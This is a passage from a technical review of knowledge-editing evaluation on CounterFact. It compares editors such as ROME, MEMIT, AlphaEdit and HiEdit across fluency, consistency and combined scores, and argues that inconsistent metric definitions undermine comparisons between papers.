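ROME's RS of 3.3 means that the model no longer writes in anything like the vocabulary of Wikipedia, since even text that does not reflect an edit normally has an RS of about 30. Its GE of 589.6 would indicate only moderate harm on its own, as it is slightly higher than KE's score after a single edit to GPT-2 XL. FT-W shows the reverse pattern, with very repetitive text that still contains some relevant words. Both columns are therefore needed to distinguish varied nonsense from repetition.

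Researchers still use both scores for long series of edits, where they reveal damage that the efficacy score misses. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into several models in batches of 100. On GPT-J, the efficacy score was 98.6% for MEMIT and 98.8% for RECT, an editor that limits the size of weight changes. Their GE scores were 546.3 and 617.3, so the model's text was much more repetitive after MEMIT's edits than after RECT's.

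These figures vary a lot between studies. *MetaKE* follows the same protocol but reports a GE of 594.2 for MEMIT on GPT-J, 48 points higher. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the two papers report GEs of 366.1 and 528.0, with an RS of about 1 in both. Once a model has collapsed, its GE seems to depend on the kind of nonsense it produces.

The differences among the best editors are tiny by comparison. In *MetaKE*'s results for LLaMA 3, PMET, AlphaEdit, a variant of AlphaEdit called BLUE, and MetaKE all score between 624.9 and 626.5. That range is 0.016 bits, or about 1% in the number of equally common sequences. It is too small to be useful evidence about fluency, although the table highlights the highest value as the best. The editors' RS values differ enough to compare, ranging from 30.3 to 34.9.

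### Changing descriptions of the Reference Score

For the edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow, the reference texts in the ROME paper are articles about other organizations based there. In the appendix to the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues instead describe "a reference Wikipedia text about o", which would be the article about Glasgow. Fang and colleagues repeat this description. *MetaKE* describes the score only as "reference mapping".

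Taken literally, the two definitions measure different things. Suppose an edit changes Percy Snow's position to goaltender. A passage that treats him as a goaltender should resemble biographies of goaltenders, which mention teams, seasons and transfers. It would probably be less similar to an article about the position, which would cover equipment and rules.

The published baselines suggest that only the wording changed. For unedited GPT-2 XL, the ROME paper reports an RS of 31.9 and the AlphaEdit paper 31.88. For unedited GPT-J, the ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit papers report 29.8, 29.4 and 29.74, which agree within the margins of error. Different reference articles would be unlikely to produce the same values on both models. The AlphaEdit figures do not seem to be copied from the earlier papers, since the AlphaEdit baselines for the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores differ slightly from the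 original ones.

Shared code probably explains this. The evaluation scripts in *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* come with instructions for adding new editors. Researchers who use the scripts get the original RS, even if their papers describe it differently. A new program written from the later description would produce scores that are not comparable with the published ones.

The same caution applies to GE. Fang and colleagues' printed formula is missing a pair of brackets, so the minus sign applies only to the term for pairs. As written, the formula would give ordinary text a score of about −4 bits, which contradicts the positive values in their table.

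## The combined score and comparisons between editing methods

With eight scores per editor, it is hard to say which editor is best, so Meng and colleagues combine three of them into one number. Their overall Score (S) is the harmonic mean of the efficacy score (ES), the paraphrase score (PS) and the neighbourhood score (NS):

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

ROME scores 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4 on GPT-2 XL, so its S is 3 / (0.01000 + 0.01037 + 0.01326), or 89.2. The unedited model scores 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1, which gives an S of 30.5.

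### How one low score pulls S down

The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. A low score has a large reciprocal, so S can never exceed three times the lowest of the three scores, however high the other two are. The table compares S with the ordinary average for single edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Editor | Lowest score | Ordinary average | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | ES, 22.2 | 41.7 | 30.5 |
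| KN | PS, 28.0 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| KE | NS, 30.9 | 63.5 | 52.2 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | NS, 6.9 | 67.5 | 18.1 |
| MEND | NS, 37.9 | 67.5 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | NS, 5.5 | 67.5 | 14.9 |
| FT+L | PS, 48.7 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| FT | NS, 40.4 | 76.1 | 65.1 |
| ROME | NS, 75.4 | 90.6 | 89.2 |

Three editors have an arithmetic mean of 67.5. Two of them, the versions of KE and MEND trained on CounterFact, promote the new object for almost every subject, and each has an S below 20. Meng and colleagues introduced S to test the trade-off between generalization and specificity, and these low scores reflect it.

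A drawback of S is that it depends mostly on the weakest test. Raising one score x by a point raises S by about S²/(3x²) points. For the CounterFact-trained MEND, an extra point of NS adds about 2.4 points to S, while an extra point of ES would add 0.007. For ROME, whose scores are closer together, the increases are 0.47 for NS and 0.27 for ES.

Editors with opposite faults can also have nearly the same S. FT fails on most neighbourhood prompts and FT+L fails on half of the paraphrases, yet their scores are 65.1 and 66.9. The margins of error of the three components suggest that this small difference is real, but the choice between the two depends on which failure matters more for the intended use.

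S also doesn't give the share of edits that pass all three tests, because it combines averages over the whole dataset. If each test were a single prompt and 80% of edits passed each one, S would be 80, but anywhere from 40% to 80% of edits could pass all three.

S also has a practical ceiling below 100. An editor with perfect ES and PS that had no effect on the neighbours would keep GPT-2 XL's original NS of 78.1, giving an S of 91.5. On GPT-J, where the original NS is 83.0, the same editor would reach 93.6. ROME scores 89.2 on GPT-2 XL and 91.5 on GPT-J, about two points below the ceiling on each. Its higher S on GPT-J therefore mostly reflects that model's better performance on the neighbours' facts before editing.

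### The same formula with harder neighbourhood prompts

ROME's high S depends on the choice of neighbourhood prompts. With the original prompts, ROME scores 22 points higher than FT+L on GPT-2 XL. CounterFact+ puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that this gives an NS of 14 for ROME and 38 for FT+L on the same model. Combining these values with the original ES and PS gives an S of about 33 for ROME and 53 for FT+L.

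That calculation uses results from two separate studies, but Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the same quantities directly. They edited GPT-2 XL with 150 randomly chosen CounterFact records and used the CounterFact+ prompts for the neighbourhood test. They also included their own editing method, distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions without the new statement in its prompt as it would make with it.

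| Editor | ES | PS | NS on CounterFact+ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| FT | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 | 25.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 | 32.3 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 | 42.2 |
| FT+L | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 51.8 |

The measured values of 32.3 and 51.8 are within about a point of the calculated ones. Such close agreement is partly luck, because with a sample of 150 records, each S has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The gap between ROME and FT+L is much larger than this margin.

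Distillation beats ROME by 10 points on the combined score, although it trails by 21 points on ES and 27 on PS. Its 9-point lead on the third test, where scores are lowest, outweighs both deficits. Fine-tuning scores slightly below even the unedited model, which contains none of the new facts.

### What S leaves out

S does not include the size of the probability gaps or the two scores for generated text, fluency and consistency. *MetaKE* reports that MEMIT had an ES of 94.8, a PS of 85.6 and an NS of 60.2 after 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL in batches of 100. These give an S of 77.3, which is higher than FT+L's score after a single edit. But MEMIT's fluency score was 472, equivalent to about 26 equally common word sequences per passage. The equivalent figure for the unedited model in the ROME paper is 77. MEMIT's consistency score was 22.1, compared with 31.9 for the same unedited model.

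S can even rise when a model breaks down. In the same experiment, ROME's three scores were 51.7, 49.1 and 50.9, about what guessing would produce. They give an S of 50.5, which is 20 points higher than the unedited model's 30.5 in the original study, because the broken model's failures are spread evenly over the three tests.

If a model's output doesn't depend on the subject, the model gives the same object the higher probability on the edit prompt and on the neighbourhood prompts, so ES and NS add up to about 100. The unedited model's sum is also close to 100, because nothing yet distinguishes the edited subject from its neighbours. A sum near 100 after editing therefore means that the edits have hardly separated the two. ROME's sum was 175.4 after single edits and 102.6 after 2,000.

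Some collapsed models score zero instead. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly 0.00 on all three tests for the editors PRUNE and RECT after they inserted 8,000 facts into Llama 3. The paper attributes this to overwritten knowledge or a collapse of the model. But a collapsed model that still produced valid, unequal probabilities would pass about half of the comparisons. Scores of zero on tests that run in opposite directions more likely come from ties or invalid numbers, which a strict "greater than" counts as failures. A collapsed model can therefore have an S of about 50 or of 0, depending on whether its probabilities are still valid and unequal.

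### From single edits to long sequences

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, one edit at a time, so each tested model contained only one inserted falsehood. Researchers now usually make many edits to the same model before testing it. The number of edits and the batch size both matter, because each new batch can disturb the facts that earlier ones inserted.

The effect on published numbers is large. ROME's S on GPT-2 XL is 89.2 in the original study and 50.5 in *MetaKE*. The method itself had not changed, and Meng and colleagues had said that it edits only one fact at a time. AlphaEdit's S on Llama 3 is 86.6 by *MetaKE*'s figures, after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and 60.8 by *HiEdit*'s, after 8,000 edits made one by one.

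Wang and colleagues chose this schedule to be harder than the earlier ones, which split 8,000 edits into 80 batches of 100 or 400 batches of 20. A paper could describe all three schedules as "8,000 sequential edits".

An average over all edits can also hide the loss of the early ones. Wang and colleagues report a separate retention score, the average of efficacy and generalization for the facts inserted first. They compare AlphaEdit with their own editor, HiEdit, which selects different layers to change for each fact. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit had the higher average over all edits (69.7 versus 61.1) but the lower retention score (47.4 versus 58.2).

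### One name for several quantities

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use "efficacy on CounterFact" for several different measurements.

| Source | Number of edits | Batch size | Meaning of "efficacy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaKE* | 2,000 | 100 | Two-way comparison |
| Wang and colleagues (*HiEdit*) | 8,000 | 1 | Two-way comparison of answers cut to equal length |
| Park and colleagues (*SUIT*) | 1,000 | 100 or smaller | Every token of the new object ranked first |
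| Kwon and colleagues (*Moir*) | Up to 20,000 | One at a time or all together | Share of the new object's tokens ranked first, with ES listed separately |

Even the two-way comparison between the new and true objects is not always computed the same way. Wang and colleagues write that the CounterFact metrics discard surplus tokens so that both answers have the same length. Suppose the new object's two tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the true object's single token has a probability of 0.2. Discarding the new object's second token leaves 0.1, which is below 0.2, so the edit fails. It would pass under the geometric mean, which is 0.3 for the new object.

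Two definitions of success can give very different results in the same experiment. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. ES was 96.1%, but the share of correct tokens was 83.0%. On paraphrases, PS was 83.1%, but the share of correct tokens was 44.3%. Someone who mistook the 44.3% for PS would conclude that the edits failed on most paraphrases, although the model preferred the new object to the true one on about five out of six.

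The unedited model's scores can help identify which scoring rule a paper used. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested editors on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Unedited Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 13.3 on efficacy and 84.5 on specificity. In *HiEdit*, unedited Llama 3 scored 7.2 and 89.8 under the two-way comparison, but only 1.0 and 21.7 when the answer had to be the most probable one. The *MoEEdit* scores fit the two-way comparison.

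They also show that the neighbourhood test counts cases in which the original object is more probable. If the code had counted cases in which the new object was more probable, the unedited model would have scored about 15 on specificity instead of 84.5. If a paper prints the inequality the wrong way round but reports a baseline this high, the error is very probably in the notation, not the results.

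The unedited model's score can also clarify how a metric is defined. Wang and colleagues describe specificity on zsRE as a comparison with the "original output". If this meant the unedited model's answers, that model would score 100 by definition. It scored 38.6, so the reference must be the correct answers in the dataset. *MetaKE*'s main results have no row for the unedited models, so readers can't make such checks.

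Papers also combine the scores differently. Gu and colleagues summarize their main results with "Utility", the ordinary average of the three scores, but use the harmonic mean in a later test of their editor's settings. Kwon and colleagues use the harmonic mean of five quantities, including measures of fluency and of whether the new fact carries over to related questions.

The type of average can change how editing methods rank. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, norm-constrained fine-tuning scored 82.4 on efficacy, 22.8 on generalization and 71.5 on specificity. AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices, scored 51.9, 49.8 and 48.1. Constrained fine-tuning ranks higher by arithmetic mean (58.9 to 49.9), but AdaLoRA ranks higher by harmonic mean (49.9 to 42.8).

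In this case the harmonic mean probably ranks the wrong editor higher. AdaLoRA's scores are all at chance level, and in a separate run on zsRE it reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 40.9% to 4.7%. Constrained fine-tuning generalized poorly but left the model working.

### Whether relative differences remain informative

A common-sense defence of CounterFact's metrics is that a score's absolute level matters little if everyone applies the same rule. A two-way comparison may overstate success, but if it does so for every editing method, a higher score still indicates the better one. This argument would also justify keeping the old metrics, since changing them would make new results hard to compare with years of earlier ones.

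The argument holds up fairly well for small changes to one editor. *MetaKE* includes an experiment on GPT-J that varies only how strongly the editor protects other facts. From no protection to the strongest setting, specificity rose from 75.97 to 77.21 while efficacy fell from 99.95 to 99.50. This is the expected trade-off, although the differences are small and come from a single run.

Kwon and colleagues' results with MEMIT support the same conclusion. When they changed the text MEMIT uses to estimate what it must preserve, the paraphrase score fell by 4.0 points under the two-way comparison and by 6.0 points under the token-based rule.

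Comparisons between different kinds of editor are less reliable. Wang and colleagues scored one 8,000-edit experiment on Llama 3 using both the two-way comparison and top-1 accuracy, a form of the argmax criterion. The last two columns of the table show harmonic means calculated from their three scores under each rule.

| Editor | Efficacy, two-way | Efficacy, top-1 | Harmonic mean, two-way | Harmonic mean, top-1 |
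|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 7.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| FT | 65.2 | 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 | 54.3 | 1.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 | 60.8 | 3.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 | 54.1 | 17.0 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 17.8 |

AlphaEdit's harmonic mean is 6 points higher than HiEdit's under the two-way rule but almost 15 points lower under the stricter one, and the order reverses in the same way on each of the three separate tests. FT, ROME, RLEdit and HiEdit are within 0.6 points of one another in the two-way column, although FT almost never made the new object the model's top prediction and HiEdit did so in nearly a third of cases.

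HiEdit adds a layer-selection step to RLEdit's design. The two methods rank in the same order under both rules, which fits the defence. But HiEdit's efficacy is 3.7 points higher than RLEdit's under top-1 accuracy and 0.2 points higher under the more lenient two-way comparison, so the two-way comparison nearly hides the improvement.

Under a stricter rule, MEMIT also lost first place in the study by Pohl and colleagues, and PRUNE ranked ahead of NSE in the *SUIT* results.

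The defence assumes that a metric overstates every editor's success by a similar amount. This is plausible for two versions of one editor, which tend to fail in the same way, but not when one editor lowers the true object's probability and another makes the new object the model's first choice. A small lead under the two-way comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that a modification helped, but weak evidence that one type of editor is better than another.

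### What makes a result comparable

A paper has to specify the scoring rule fully, not just refer to "efficacy" or "the standard CounterFact metrics". For a two-way comparison, readers need to know how the program combines the tokens of a long answer and whether it trims them. For the argmax criterion, they need to know whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit. For generated text, they need to know the length and the matching rule. The paper should also say whether the neighbourhood prompts are the original ones or those of CounterFact+.

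It also has to state the exact model, the number of edits, the batch size, and whether testing takes place after each batch or only at the end. The number of records and any filtering matter too, because removing facts the model didn't know changes the baseline. The same table should include the unedited model's scores on the same prompts.

Finally, papers should report ES, PS and NS separately alongside any combined score and name the type of average used, because readers can't recover the three components from S. If two papers differ on any of these points, the safest way to compare their editors is to rerun both under one protocol.
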